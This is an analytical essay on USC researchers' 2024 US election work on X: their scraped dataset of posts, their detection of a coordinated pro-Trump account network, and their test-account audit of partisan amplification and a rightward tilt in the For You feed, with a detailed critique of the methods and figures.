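# Emilio Ferrara's research on the 2024 US election and algorithmic amplification on X

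## The 2024 election project and its public dataset of posts on X

Emilio Ferrara, a professor of computer science and communication at the University of Southern California (USC), heads the HUMANS Lab, a research group there. Ferrara's earlier work dealt largely with bots, which are accounts run by software, and their role in online debate about the 2016 and 2020 US presidential elections. With Luca Luceri of USC's Information Sciences Institute, Ferrara leads the 2024 Election Integrity Initiative, in which students and volunteers gathered election material from several platforms. *Tracking the 2024 US Presidential Election Chatter on TikTok* (Pinto, Bickham and colleagues, 2024) describes 3.14 million TikTok videos. *Unfiltered Conversations* (2024) covers 1.5 million posts from Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, and *Unearthing a Billion Telegram Posts about the 2024 U.S. Presidential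 Election* (2024) covers the messaging service Telegram.

In autumn 2024 Ferrara's group also released two pieces of work on X, formerly Twitter. Balasubramanian, Zou and colleagues (2024) published a dataset of 22 million election posts. For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) created and controlled 120 test accounts and recorded what appeared in their "For You" feeds, the default timeline on X, where software chooses and orders the posts. The dataset is evidence of what people posted, and the audit is evidence of what X showed its users. These can differ greatly, because people can write a large number of posts that nobody sees.

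### Why outside researchers scrape X

Until 2023, Twitter was unusually generous with its data. Qualified academics could use its application programming interface (API), which lets outside programs request posts, to retrieve 10 million posts a month and search the full archive for free, according to Computing's *Twitter confirms*. More than 17,500 academic papers had used the platform's data since 2020, according to WIRED's *Twitter’s $42,000-per-Month API Prices Out Nearly Everyone*. The company ended free access in early 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought it. Computing had put the price of keeping the same access at $100 a month, but the $42,000 a month in WIRED's headline explains what researchers did next. Reddit soon restricted its free API too, and *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) treats Twitter's decision as the start of a wider closure.

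Ferrara's group had relied on the free streaming API to collect posts for its dataset on the previous election. The first release, described in *#Election2020* (Chen, Deb and Ferrara, 2020), held 240,225,806 posts from 20 June to 6 September 2020. Twitter's rules let the group share only the posts' ID numbers, which other researchers had to look up through the API to recover the text. The closure of the free API therefore hurt old datasets as well as new ones, because a list of IDs is not much use to someone who can't afford the lookups.

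That left scraping, in which a program reads and copies the pages that X displays in a browser. Balasubramanian and colleagues state that they work within the platform's terms, but Fortune (2023) reported that the terms taking effect in September 2023 forbid "crawling or scraping the Services in any form, for any purpose" without prior written consent. Their statement seems hard to reconcile with those terms unless X gave that consent.

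In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, partly for banning independent data collection, according to Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. X has since promised to give eligible researchers free data and end its contractual ban on scraping, and it has six months from July 2026 to do so, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). Musk is seeking to overturn the fine, and the United States has announced plans to join his effort, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

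Researchers might still need to scrape even if official data were free. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) compared the posts that test accounts saw on Instagram during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections with what Meta's research service would supply. The service's minimum follower count alone excluded 49.35% of the posts.

### How the For You feed chooses posts

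Twitter, now X, released much of the feed's code in March 2023 and explained the main steps. When a user opens the feed, the system gathers about 1,500 candidate posts from a pool of hundreds of millions. Some are in-network posts, from accounts the user follows. For these, a model estimates how likely the user is to interact with each author. The rest are out-of-network posts, from accounts the user does not follow. The system finds some of these by tracing the graph of follows and engagements, looking for posts that engaged people the user follows or people with similar tastes. It also sorts users and posts into about 145,000 overlapping communities and picks posts that are popular in the user's communities. By 2023, methods like this, which match by similarity, supplied more out-of-network posts than tracing the graph did.

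A neural network with about 48 million parameters then predicts the probability of several kinds of engagement for each candidate post. The ranking score is a weighted sum of those predictions. Li and Gao (2026) report in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the 2023 weights included 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Filters and rules of thumb then adjust the list for variety, and the system mixes in advertisements. X has since revised the algorithm, but this is the published design closest in time to the 2024 campaign.

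Ye and colleagues report that about half of the posts in the feed in 2024 were out-of-network, meaning they came from accounts the user didn't follow. They call this an increase from 37% in 2023, but that is doubtful because Twitter's own description from March 2023 already gave 50% as the average. The level matters more here than the trend, because if half the feed is out-of-network, X's software strongly influences which political voices a user sees. A list of what people posted isn't enough to work out what the software showed each user.

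Li and Gao found that the median post in a later, larger release of the USC collection had only 17 views. This low figure may partly reflect timing, since a scraper records a post's view count at the moment of collection and misses any later views. Najafi, Iannucci and colleagues (2026) make this point about such datasets in general in *Social Media Data Toolkit*.

### The first release

The November 2024 release covers posts from 1 May to 31 July 2024. The group's scraper works through a web browser, submitting search queries built from a list of tracked keywords and copying the posts that X returns. It stores each post's type, text and any media, along with details about the user. Studies that use the collection also report likes, reposts, replies and quotes. A project at UCLA complains that the HUMANS Lab does not disclose how its scraper works, though the dataset paper includes pseudo-code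 in an appendix.

The team added keywords as events unfolded, including terms for the shooting at Trump on 13 July and his choice of JD Vance as running mate two days later.

X limits scrapers to reading about 2,300 posts an hour per account. Twenty-two million posts in 92 days is almost 10,000 an hour, so the team would have needed at least five accounts running continuously to keep pace with posting.

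### What the counts can show

"Biden" appears 11.07 million times in the release and "Trump" 5.73 million times, but this ratio is not a usable measure of the attention each received on X, because the two names were not tracked in the same way. The keyword list contains the bare word "Biden", but it has Trump only in longer forms such as "Donald Trump", "Trump2024" and "trumptrain". A post reading "Trump won the debate" would therefore be collected only if it also contained another tracked term. Many of the 5.73 million appearances of "Trump" must come from posts collected through another keyword, quite often "Biden", though this is an inference from the published table and not something Balasubramanian and colleagues report. In the 2020 project, Chen and colleagues tracked both bare surnames from mid-September of that year, so its later months do not have this imbalance.

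The list is uneven in other places too. It contains "conservative" but not "liberal". It includes Trump's slogan as "MAGA", "ultramaga" and "makeamericagreatagain", along with "letsgobrandon", a jibe at Biden, and "WWG1WGA", a motto of the QAnon conspiracy movement. The Democratic side has "voteblue2024" and "bidenharris2024" but fewer slogans overall. Any difference in the raw volume of left-wing and right-wing posts in this collection would therefore partly reflect which terms are on the list.

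Hashtags and mentions show the same thing from another angle. Minici, Cinus and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering coordinated cross-platform information operations*, a study from the same initiative, print the most frequent ones. They seem to have swapped the two labels, since their "hashtags" include the usernames of individual commentators and their "mentions" include campaign slogans. With the labels put back, the leading entries are these:

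| Hashtag | Count | Mentioned user | Count |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| #MAGA | 430,493 | @GOP | 423,427 |
| #Trump2024 | 246,652 | @JoeBiden | 358,955 |
| #BidenHarris2024 | 150,954 | @TheDemocrats | 208,307 |
| #Biden | 123,121 | @POTUS | 199,869 |
| #Trump | 121,629 | @elonmusk | 146,573 |

Minici and colleagues call the top entries balanced across the political spectrum. Among the ten leading hashtags, however, those naming Trump or the MAGA slogan have about 889,000 uses, compared with about 332,000 for those naming Biden. The word count instead puts Biden ahead, by a smaller ratio of nearly two to one. Neither count is reliable evidence of the mood on the platform, because several of these hashtags are themselves tracked keywords.

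It is unclear how many posts the scraper missed. Balasubramanian and colleagues claim near-total coverage, which is hard to reconcile with the hourly cap they describe. The dataset averages about 239,000 posts a day, while the first release of the 2020 dataset averaged about 3 million. That gap by itself is weak evidence of missed posts, because the keywords and collection methods differed and the platform had changed considerably in four years.

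Li and Gao worked with a later release of 40,302,075 posts from 1 May to 30 November 2024. If that is the whole collection, August to November added between 18 and 22.5 million posts, depending on how one counts the first release. That is at most about 185,000 a day, compared with at least 194,000 a day from May to July. It is very unlikely that people on X talked less about the election as it got closer. Either the cap limited how fast posts were collected or the keywords became outdated. The keywords probably played some part, because Biden left the race on 21 July and the broadest political term on the list became less relevant. The first release stops ten days after that, so it mostly documents a contest between Biden and Trump, with a short final period about Kamala Harris.

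The dataset is a large sample with an unknown sampling rate, so it is better suited to studying what particular users do and how particular links or images spread than to measuring how much support or attention each side had.

### A search for coordinated accounts

The study by Minici and colleagues is an example of the former. It covers the same three months and reports 17,826,799 distinct posts by 2,699,777 users. Its data almost certainly come from the same collection as the public dataset, because both papers report the same figures for GOP (423,427) and for links to foxnews.com (43,964), and separate scrapes would not match exactly. Neither paper explains why one total is 22 million and the other 17.8 million. The smaller total may leave out repeats, since it counts "distinct" posts and a post that matches three keywords can turn up in three searches.

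Minici and colleagues looked for information operations, in which a group of accounts poses as unconnected people to push a message. Their method describes each user only by the web addresses that user posted. It gives rare addresses more weight because two users who link to the same obscure site may have more in common than two who link to Fox News. It then connects users with similar link profiles. For May 2024, this produced a network of roughly 2,000 users and 7,000 connections. The researchers kept only users above the 99th percentile of eigenvector centrality, which is high for users with many connections to other well-connected users.

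That left 34 accounts. Fifteen had the same misspelled sentence in their profiles, asking whether readers were tired of fake news. The group promoted a YouTube channel and six mock news sites with conservative, pro-Trump content. Four of the sites were copies of one another. Four of the accounts posted AI-generated images of the candidates. Searching June and July for users with nearly identical link-sharing habits brought the total to 40. By 1 July more than 500 accounts had shared the sites, and posts linking to them averaged 5,600 a day before settling at around 1,000. X had suspended only eight of the original 34 accounts by 25 October 2024.

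A percentile cut-off always flags some accounts, even in a network made up entirely of genuine supporters, so the statistics alone would not show deceit. The group reports precision above 99% for a conservative cut-off on earlier, verified operations, which makes the result more credible. The stronger evidence is that the researchers found copied profiles and cloned sites when they checked the accounts by hand, and the method had used neither to select those accounts. The study does not establish who ran the network. It also probably undercounts, as Minici and colleagues say, because the method would miss a campaign that coordinates its wording and posts no links. Gaps in the collection matter less here than they would for a comparison of the candidates, because missing posts could hide part of the network but are unlikely to create the appearance of one.

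### Other uses of election posts from X

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), also from Ferrara's group, classified about 12% of images and 1.4% of texts in a large set of 2024 election posts as AI-generated (*Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*). About 10% of the users who spread these images accounted for 80% of them.

Li and Gao, outside researchers at Georgia Tech and Arizona State, used the USC collection to calibrate a simulation of X's 2023 ranking system. They tested whether the system's weighted sum of predicted engagement favours posts that link to unreliable sources. Among posts with equal total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement on low-credibility posts and 46.4% on high-credibility ones. Because a weighted sum lets plenty of predicted likes and reposts make up for missing replies, low-credibility posts can still rank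 well. In the simulation, changing the weights did little or made matters worse, but holding a post back until the system predicted enough replies and quotes narrowed the gap.

Li and Gao's simulated feed is a model of X fitted to the dataset's records of posts and reactions. Those records contain no user's actual timeline, so a reconstruction like this is about as close as the dataset can get to the For You feed. Ye and colleagues therefore based their audit on 9.79 million posts collected from the timelines of their own test accounts, rather than on the dataset's 22 million posts. They collected these between 2 October and 19 November 2024, starting two months after the period covered by the public dataset's first release.

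## How the audit of X's feed was carried out

Researchers who audit a feed usually collect it twice, once as the software ranks it and once in chronological order, and attribute the difference to the algorithm. *More Accounts, Fewer Links* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2021) did this on Twitter with eight test accounts, as did *Auditing algorithmic bias on Twitter* (Bartley, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2021), which Ferrara co-wrote. The comparison works only for in-network posts, because the chronological feed has no out-of-network posts. Bandy and Diakopoulos could identify out-of-network posts by checking each post against everything the followed accounts had posted, but they had no unranked version to compare them with.

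Ye and colleagues therefore used more test accounts as their baseline. One group followed a politically balanced list of sources, two other groups followed partisan lists, and the researchers compared what X recommended to each. This comparison shows how X's recommendations change with the politics of the people and outlets a user follows, whereas a chronological baseline would show how ranking changes a feed. The comparison would therefore miss any boost that X gave someone's posts equally in every feed. But chronological order isn't neutral either, since it favours people who post often, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024) point out in *Auditing the audits*.

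### Test accounts as a research method

The method descends from studies of housing discrimination that US government economists developed in the 1970s. In a typical later version, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under different names, such as Emily and Lakisha, and compare the replies. Sandvig and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed auditing online platforms the same way, with computer programs in place of the fictitious applicants, and called this a sock puppet audit. They valued the control it gives researchers but expected US computer-crime law to make it unworkable in many important cases, because it involves feeding a company false data. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, cite a later court decision that they read as allowing researchers to break a platform's terms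 of service.

Critics usually complain that test accounts are unrealistic. In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) warn that findings from such accounts may not hold for real people. The findings can also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits of the platform, which took about nine person-months, and found that the situation had changed significantly in three years.

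### Whom the test accounts followed

Ye and colleagues created four groups of 30 test accounts. They chose news outlets at random from the AllSides Media Bias Chart, which rates outlets from left to right, and added politicians and party accounts by hand.

| Group | News outlets followed | Politicians and party accounts followed |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | None |
| Left-leaning | 7 centre-left, 3 left | Kamala Harris, Tim Walz, House Democrats, Senate Democrats |
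| Right-leaning | 7 centre-right, 3 right | Donald Trump, JD Vance, House Republicans, Senate Republicans |
| Balanced | 5 centre-left, 5 centre-right | Kamala Harris, Donald Trump |

The last row gives the most likely reading of an ambiguous sentence, which could also mean five outlets in total. Either way, the balanced accounts follow no strongly partisan outlets and no congressional party accounts. The partisan groups therefore differ from this baseline both in which side they favour and in how partisan their sources are, and the design cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

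The 30 accounts in each group are close to repeats of one another, so they don't represent 30 different kinds of Democrat or Republican. They show how much the feed varies by chance for one kind of profile, which lets the researchers test whether two groups differ by more than that.

Earlier auditors often copied the follow lists of real people. Bandy and Diakopoulos, for example, picked eight typical users from a sample of people who followed members of Congress, then had each test account follow the same accounts as one of those users, from about 60 to 690. Ye and colleagues avoided this because real people also follow athletes, musicians and friends, which would make political recommendations harder to study.

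Each partisan test account follows only 14 accounts, whereas Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that three-quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150. Using a simulated platform fitted to data from volunteers, they found that the number of accounts followed affects an audit's results. They are inconsistent about the direction of the effect, writing in one place that a short list may exaggerate the gap between ranked and chronological feeds, and in another that the gap widens as the list grows. Their simulation also included no out-of-network posts, so their findings are a reason for caution about Ye and colleagues' audit but can't be used to correct its results.

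X requires new users to choose at least three interests. A program chose these at random for each test account, along with a birthdate between 1990 and 1999. Randomising keeps these details from differing systematically between political groups, but it doesn't remove their effect. A neutral account follows nobody, so its three interests may be among the little information X has about it. The researchers also collected the feeds through a VPN, a service that masks a computer's location, to reduce the influence of place on the recommendations.

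### Why the accounts never liked, replied or clicked

Some auditors let their accounts act, as Chen, Pacheco and colleagues (2021) did in *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*. They gave each of 15 Twitter bots one news source to follow, then had the bots post, like and follow at random for almost five months. One bot that started from a centre-right source happened to follow CNN and ended up connected mostly to liberal accounts. Such chance events were acceptable in a study of the whole environment, including other people's reactions, but in an audit of the feed they would make it hard to separate X's choices from the effects of each bot's history.

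Ye and colleagues wanted to avoid a feedback loop in which an account's reactions shape its feed and the feed shapes its next reactions. They add that partisan accounts might interact with recommendations in different ways, which would make the groups hard to compare. An auditor who scripts likes has to decide what a typical Republican or Democrat would like, and the results depend partly on that decision. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti make a related criticism of a YouTube audit whose accounts blindly followed the site's recommendations, which real viewers don't do. Passive accounts seem the better choice for the narrow question of what X recommends based on a follow list.

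The audit's test accounts are a poor model of an established user because X ranks posts by predicted engagement, and these accounts had no record of engagement to predict from. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their audit misses personalisation based on a user's activity. Morosini and colleagues, who use AI agents to make test accounts behave more realistically, classify it as a passive audit.

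Even a passive account may send signals that affect its recommendations. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* found that watching a video affected later recommendations on TikTok more than any other action tested. If X similarly takes into account how long posts stay on screen, a program that scrolls at a steady pace would at least send much the same signal for every post.

### Collecting the feeds

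Over the 49 days of the audit, a program opened each account's For You feed four times a day to catch changes as news broke and topics trended. It copied about 500 posts per session for each neutral account and about 700 for each of the others. The neutral group reached its full size on 11 October. The other three groups appeared consistently from about 7 October and reached full size shortly afterwards.

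With all 120 accounts running, the schedule would yield about 312,000 posts a day, so the 9.79 million posts collected equal roughly 31 days of full collection, out of 49. The gradual start and a later loss of neutral accounts explain part of the shortfall, and missed or shortened sessions probably explain the rest.

The feeds had this average make-up:

| Share of posts in the feed | Neutral | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Balanced |
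|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Out-of-network | 100% | 59.23% | 55.88% | 62.27% |
| Reposts | 0.15% | 2.93% | 2.54% | 2.41% |
| Quote posts | 1.37% | 8.67% | 12.65% | 11.98% |
| Advertisements | 1.36% | 7.43% | 7.21% | 7.84% |

The neutral accounts followed nobody and so could not receive in-network posts, which means the first figure for that group is a result of the design. In the other groups, the out-of-network share is higher than the half that Ye and colleagues give as typical, possibly because fourteen followed accounts do not post enough to fill half of a 700-post feed four times a day.

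The neutral accounts were the hardest to maintain. X disabled the feed of any account that still followed nobody after seven days, so the team kept creating replacements. "Thirty neutral accounts" therefore means about 30 working at any one time. If each lasted seven days, keeping 30 running from 11 October to 5 November would take roughly 100 accounts. During the election period, X disabled the feeds of new accounts that followed nobody as soon as they were created, which left about ten older neutral accounts after 5 November. Ye and colleagues do not explain how those ten outlasted the seven-day limit. The neutral data come mostly from the weeks before the vote and, if X enforced its limit, mostly from accounts less than a week old.

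### Measuring exposure

Counting how often someone's posts appear would treat the first post in a feed and the five-hundredth alike. Ye and colleagues instead give each post a weight that falls with its rank *r*, its position in the feed. For a feed of 500 posts the weight is

*p*(*r*) = 1.009 · e^(−0.0120*r*)

The first post in a feed has a weight of 0.997 and the hundredth has a weight of 0.304. A recommended user's exposure in one test account's feed is the total weight of that user's posts, divided by the number of posts collected from the feed and multiplied by 1,000. For example, if a user's posts appear at ranks 1, 50 and 200 in a feed of 500 posts, their weights are 0.997, 0.554 and 0.092. These add up to 1.642, so the user's exposure is about 3.3 per 1,000 posts, compared with 6 if the posts were not weighted.

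The researchers chose the curve so that the top fifth of the feed receives about 70% of the total weight. They took that proportion from *Fifteen Seconds of Fame* (Guinaudeau, Munger and Votta, 2022), a study of political videos on TikTok and YouTube. According to Ye and colleagues, the study shows that the top 20% of an account's videos receive more than 70% of its views. That finding doesn't directly measure how far down a feed people read, so the curve is an assumption about attention on X.

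Ye and colleagues' weighting curve is probably too flat. Bandy and Diakopoulos cite a study of Facebook in which about 20% of people clicked on the first item in the feed and 5–6% on the fortieth, a drop of roughly three-quarters. On Ye and colleagues' curve, the weight drops by only 37% between those positions. Clicking isn't the same as seeing, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also measured 256,000 sessions by volunteers and found a median of 30 posts per session. The first 30 posts carry only about 30% of the weight in a 500-post feed, so most of a recommended user's score can come from positions that a typical session never reaches. The measure therefore describes what X had queued for an account better than it estimates what a person would have read.

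### Measuring inequality

The second measure, the Gini coefficient, is better known from studies of income. Here it describes how unevenly a single test account's feed spreads exposure over the recommended users in it:

*G* = (sum of |*E*ᵢ − *E*ⱼ| over all *i* and *j*) / (2*n*²*Ē*)

*E*ᵢ and *E*ⱼ are the exposures of two recommended users, *n* is the number of recommended users and *Ē* is their average exposure. For example, four users with exposures of 1, 1, 1 and 5 have an average exposure of 2. Three pairs differ by 4, and the formula counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 24. The denominator is 2 × 16 × 2 = 64, so the coefficient is 0.375. If all four had the same exposure, it would be 0.

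The calculation includes only users whose posts reached a test account at least once. Counting the many other users of X would push the coefficient much closer to 1, so it is more useful for comparing the four groups than for measuring inequality on X as a whole.

### Measuring amplification

The amplification ratio compares one recommended user's average exposure in a partisan group with the same user's average in the balanced group. For the left-leaning accounts it is

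*a* = ((*E*left + 1) / (*E*balanced + 1) − 1) × 100%

An exposure of 2 in left-leaning accounts and 1 in balanced ones gives 3/2 − 1, or 50%. Exposures of 0.2 and 0.1 give 1.2/1.1 − 1, or about 9%, even though the first is again double the second. Adding 1 to both exposures before dividing prevents division by zero when a user never appears in the balanced feeds, and it keeps a few stray appearances from producing an enormous ratio. It also shrinks real differences for rarely shown users, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that a user was shown 50% more often. A user with an exposure of 1 in the balanced group who never appears in the left-leaning feeds scores −50%, not −100%.

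The ratio largely cancels out how much someone posts, because it compares the same person's appearances in two groups' feeds over much the same period, and a prolific commentator has more chances to appear in both. Exposure alone doesn't correct for posting volume, but it is the only one of the measures that shows who dominates the neutral accounts' feeds.

Ye and colleagues adapted the ratio from Huszár and colleagues, who used Twitter's internal data to compare the reach of politicians' posts in ranked and chronological feeds. In that study, "amplification" means that ranking gave a post more reach than chronological order would have. The 2024 audit compares ranked feeds with each other, so "amplification" in the audit means only that X showed someone's posts more to one kind of follower than to another.

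### From the first version to the published one

Ye and colleagues posted a first version on 4 November 2024, the day before the election, and called its findings preliminary. It used the same four groups and the same measures, but its data ended on 28 October, after about three weeks of full collection, and included just over 5 million posts. Out-of-network posts made up 56–59% of the feeds of accounts that followed at least one other account. The version published in June 2025 includes data up to two weeks after the vote and has nearly twice as many posts.

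The analysis of the neutral accounts changed more between versions than the design did. In the first version, the researchers judged the political balance of the 20 most prominent recommended users by reading through the list. In the published version, they calculated the left's and the right's shares of exposure and also included the top 50 and top 100 users.

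## What the audit found and how far the findings reach

Ye and colleagues report that in every group of test accounts, a minority of recommended users received much of the exposure. They also report that partisan test accounts saw more of users who shared their politics, and that neutral ones saw more of the right than of the left. The evidence is strongest for the amplification of like-minded users, which is also the least surprising result. The evidence for a rightward tilt is weaker, partly because one of its main figures changed between versions of the paper without explanation.

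### Concentration on a few users

The average Gini coefficient exceeds 0.45. A feed would score 0.45 if a fifth of its recommended users took 65% of the exposure, with equal shares within that fifth and within the rest. Right-leaning test accounts had the highest coefficients, followed by balanced, left-leaning and neutral ones. Every pair of groups differed at p < 0.001 on the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in another. Ye and colleagues show the group averages only in a chart, so the size of the differences is hard to judge. With 30 near-identical accounts in each group, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

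Ye and colleagues interpret the result as popularity bias, a tendency to recommend people who are already popular. Their list of the most recommended users partly supports this. Of the 67 users listed, 47 have more than a million followers, and Elon Musk has the most, with about 203 million. But the list also includes Canles, a shoe brand with 7,407 followers, and the betting site Kalshi. Both appear to be advertisers, and the researchers do not say whether they removed advertisements before calculating exposure. Neutral feeds had far fewer advertisements than the others, so repeated advertisements could explain some of the difference in inequality.

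Ye and colleagues attribute the low coefficient for neutral accounts to "cold start", meaning that X has little information about a new user's tastes and so recommends a wider range of people. Small samples could also explain it, a possibility they do not discuss. X cut off most neutral accounts after seven days, by which time each could have collected about 14,000 posts, while a right-leaning account could have collected more than 100,000 over the whole audit. In a small sample, many recommended users appear just once, which makes them look more equal than they are. For example, if rank is ignored, ten posts from ten people give a coefficient of 0, even if one of the ten would have gone on to dominate the feed.

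They do compare their result with the coefficients of 0.6 to 0.7 that Bartley and colleagues found for posts from followed accounts on Twitter. They call the two levels similar, but the comparison is weak. In the simple feed described above, a coefficient of 0.65 would mean that the top fifth took 85% of the exposure, not 65%. The samples also differ greatly, because Bartley and colleagues' test accounts scrolled through only about 30 posts at a time, for about three weeks. The amount of data can change a Gini coefficient considerably. *Selective Exposure shapes the Facebook News Diet* (2019), for example, rescales its coefficients because sparse data would otherwise push them upwards.

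The choice of which people to include in the calculation matters even more. In *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics*, Lazovich, Belli and colleagues (2022) used Twitter's internal records of more than 100 million people who posted in August 2021, including those whose posts drew no reaction. They found Gini coefficients above 0.95 for views, likes, replies and every other kind of engagement they measured. The researchers, most of whom worked at Twitter, considered the Gini coefficient hard to interpret. They preferred to report the share of engagement that went to the top 1% of these users, which was more than 70% for every kind of engagement.

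Lazovich and colleagues also found that out-of-network recommendations spread views less equally than in-network ones. In their explanation, a new follower adds one potential reader to an author's in-network audience but also gives the author a way to reach that follower's own followers, so out-of-network reach can grow faster than the follower count. A system like this would concentrate exposure on popular people without favouring either party. The higher coefficient in right-leaning feeds may only mean that the audience for conservative posts on X is concentrated on fewer popular people.

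### Amplification of like-minded users

For each partisan group, Ye and colleagues compared the exposure of the 50 most recommended users with their exposure in the balanced feeds. In left-leaning feeds, the three most amplified users were Ron Filipkowski, a former federal prosecutor who criticises conservatives; the liberal commentary account "Mueller, She Wrote"; and the actor George Takei. The three whose exposure fell most were Musk and the right-wing activists Charlie Kirk and Jack Posobiec. In right-leaning feeds, the conservative commentators who post as catturd2, atensnut and DC_Draino gained the most exposure, while JoJoFromJerz, acnewsitics and Tristan Snell, all on the liberal side, lost the most.

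The leading partisan voices on each side had amplification ratios above 50%, and their exposure rose by more than those ratios suggest. Among amplified users, the mean ratio was 36.76% in left-leaning feeds and 30.29% in right-leaning ones, which Ye and colleagues found to be a significant difference at the 0.05 level. They found no significant difference between left- and right-leaning feeds in how much exposure de-amplified users lost.

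These averages partly follow from how the researchers chose the users, because people who rank high in left-leaning feeds will probably score higher there than in balanced feeds. The figure of 36.76% also leaves out everyone whose exposure fell, so it would be positive whatever X did. It does not estimate how much X amplifies a typical left-leaning user.

The users who lost exposure are better evidence, because this selection method makes them harder to find. If the 50 came from each group's own feeds, as the wording suggests, Snell was prominent in the right-leaning feeds and even more prominent in the balanced ones. Ye and colleagues tested each of the 100 ratios at the 0.05 level and report no correction for multiple tests, so about five would look significant by chance even if the feeds did not differ. Five is too few to explain the overall pattern, which also appears in the separate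 lists of each group's top 20, where partisan test accounts saw mostly their own side.

X's recommendations clearly changed with the politics of the follow list, but the change is hard to interpret because ordinary personalisation would produce the same result. A test account that follows Kamala Harris, Tim Walz and the House Democrats resembles the accounts of many real Democrats. A system that matches users by similar tastes would show it more posts by Filipkowski than by Kirk, even without any rule about politics.

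The choice of baseline also affects what "de-amplified" means. The balanced test accounts follow Donald Trump, which gave X a reason to recommend Musk to them. The left-leaning accounts don't follow Trump, and Musk's low score in their feeds may reflect only that difference. It is not evidence that X hid Musk's posts from Democrats. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their balanced accounts may not capture X's behaviour across different kinds of users or in other countries, but they do not raise this problem.

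Ferrara and his coauthors conclude that X can reinforce echo chambers, in which people mostly meet views they already hold. They also suggest that a new user's recommendations "quickly become filled with like-minded voices" after a few partisan follows, but they don't report how quickly this happens, since they give no results by account age. The effect would probably be weaker for someone who also follows friends and football clubs, because X would have other things to recommend.

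Earlier audits had found Twitter's recommendations more centrist, and Ye and colleagues think the algorithm may have changed since then. The results could also differ because the earlier studies used different baselines and kinds of accounts.

The greater amplification on the left deserves little weight. In November 2024, Ye and colleagues posted a version with means of 41.86% and 27.99%, a gap of about 14 percentage points. With three more weeks of data, the gap fell to 6.5 points. It also depends on how far each side's list of sources departs from the balanced list. The researchers matched the number of outlets in each AllSides category but did not otherwise try to equalise those departures.

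### The rightward tilt in neutral feeds

The published paper gives these shares of exposure among the users that X recommended most to neutral test accounts. The last column is the remainder:

| Recommended users counted | Right-leaning | Left-leaning | Neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Top 20 | 30.16% | 12.92% | 56.92% |
| Top 50 | 35.26% | 22.34% | 42.40% |
| Top 100 | 31.39% | 20.83% | 47.78% |

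The right leads in every row, but its lead shrinks from 17 percentage points to 13 and then to 11 as the pool widens. About half of the exposure went to people with neither label. The list of most recommended users across all groups includes a sports reporter and users who post animal videos, history clips and film news. Such users probably make up much of the unlabelled share. The percentages also appear to be shares of the top users' exposure only. Neutral feeds were the least concentrated, so 30% of the top 20's exposure could be a much smaller share of the whole feed.

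The top-20 row has a more serious problem. In a version dated 12 November 2024, Ye and colleagues gave the left-leaning share as 29.34%, almost level with the right's 30.16%. The other five shares are identical to two decimal places in both versions, although the dataset had nearly doubled by publication. Recalculating them with that much new data would almost certainly have changed them slightly, so the published figures probably still describe the feeds up to 28 October.

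Ye and colleagues do not explain why the one figure changed. They may have corrected an error or introduced one. The new figure of 12.92% equals the gap between the right and the left in the top 50, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. If 29.34% is correct, the tilt almost disappears among the 20 most prominent users and shows up only in the larger pools. In the top-50 and top-100 figures, which are safer to rely on, the right leads by roughly three to two. Ye and colleagues report no significance test for the tilt in any row.

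The labels also add some uncertainty. Ye and colleagues inferred each person's politics from X profiles and outside sources such as Wikipedia, and they warn that the labels may be wrong or out of date. Their stated rule depends on affiliation with a party or with an outlet of known leaning, which is easier to apply to Barack Obama than to catturd2, an influencer known for political satire. They do not report whether a second person labelled the users independently. In a group of 20, changing one label could move a share by several percentage points.

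Even a perfectly measured tilt could have more than one explanation. X might have a rule that favours the right, or right-leaning users might post more, have more followers or attract more engagement. In the second case, a system that ranks posts by predicted engagement would show more of their posts without any political rule. The audit cannot separate these explanations because it has no record of the posts that X could have recommended but didn't. One check would be to compare the tilt with the politics of everything people posted in those weeks, but the USC dataset covers the two parties too unevenly for that. The audit also contains no evidence about what anyone at X intended.

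Ye and colleagues describe the balanced accounts' top recommendations as a roughly even mix of left and right, though they give no percentages. If X had strongly boosted right-leaning users in every feed, the balanced accounts' feeds would probably have leaned right too. A weak boost could still have gone unnoticed, or one that X applied only in the feeds of users it knew very little about.

The finding therefore applies only to the first days of a new account that follows nobody. Ye and colleagues worry that partisan recommendations at that stage could shape a newcomer's later preferences. That is plausible, since people may follow whomever they see first, but the audit could not test it because the neutral accounts never followed anyone. Ye and colleagues also warn that the interests, ages and locations assigned to the accounts may still have affected the recommendations, despite the randomisation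 and the VPN, and that feeds collected around an election may differ from those at quieter times.

### Commentators, influencers and paid verification

Ye and colleagues were struck by how many of the recommended users are political commentators and influencers rather than politicians or news organisations. They say this was clearest in the neutral feeds. The combined list includes Obama, Harris, Trump and Joe Biden's presidential account, but none of the large American newspapers or television networks. It also includes several commentators with fewer than a million followers.

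One reason for this is that, for the three groups that followed someone, Ye and colleagues left out the outlets and politicians that the test accounts already followed. This removed some of the most likely institutional entries from the list. It does not affect the neutral accounts, so the pattern there is better evidence.

Ferrara and his colleagues describe the prominence of influencers as a shift in what X's algorithm favours. But the earlier studies they cite covered mainly media outlets and elected politicians, and could not have shown how much exposure influencers received. Influencers may have been just as prominent on Twitter in 2020.

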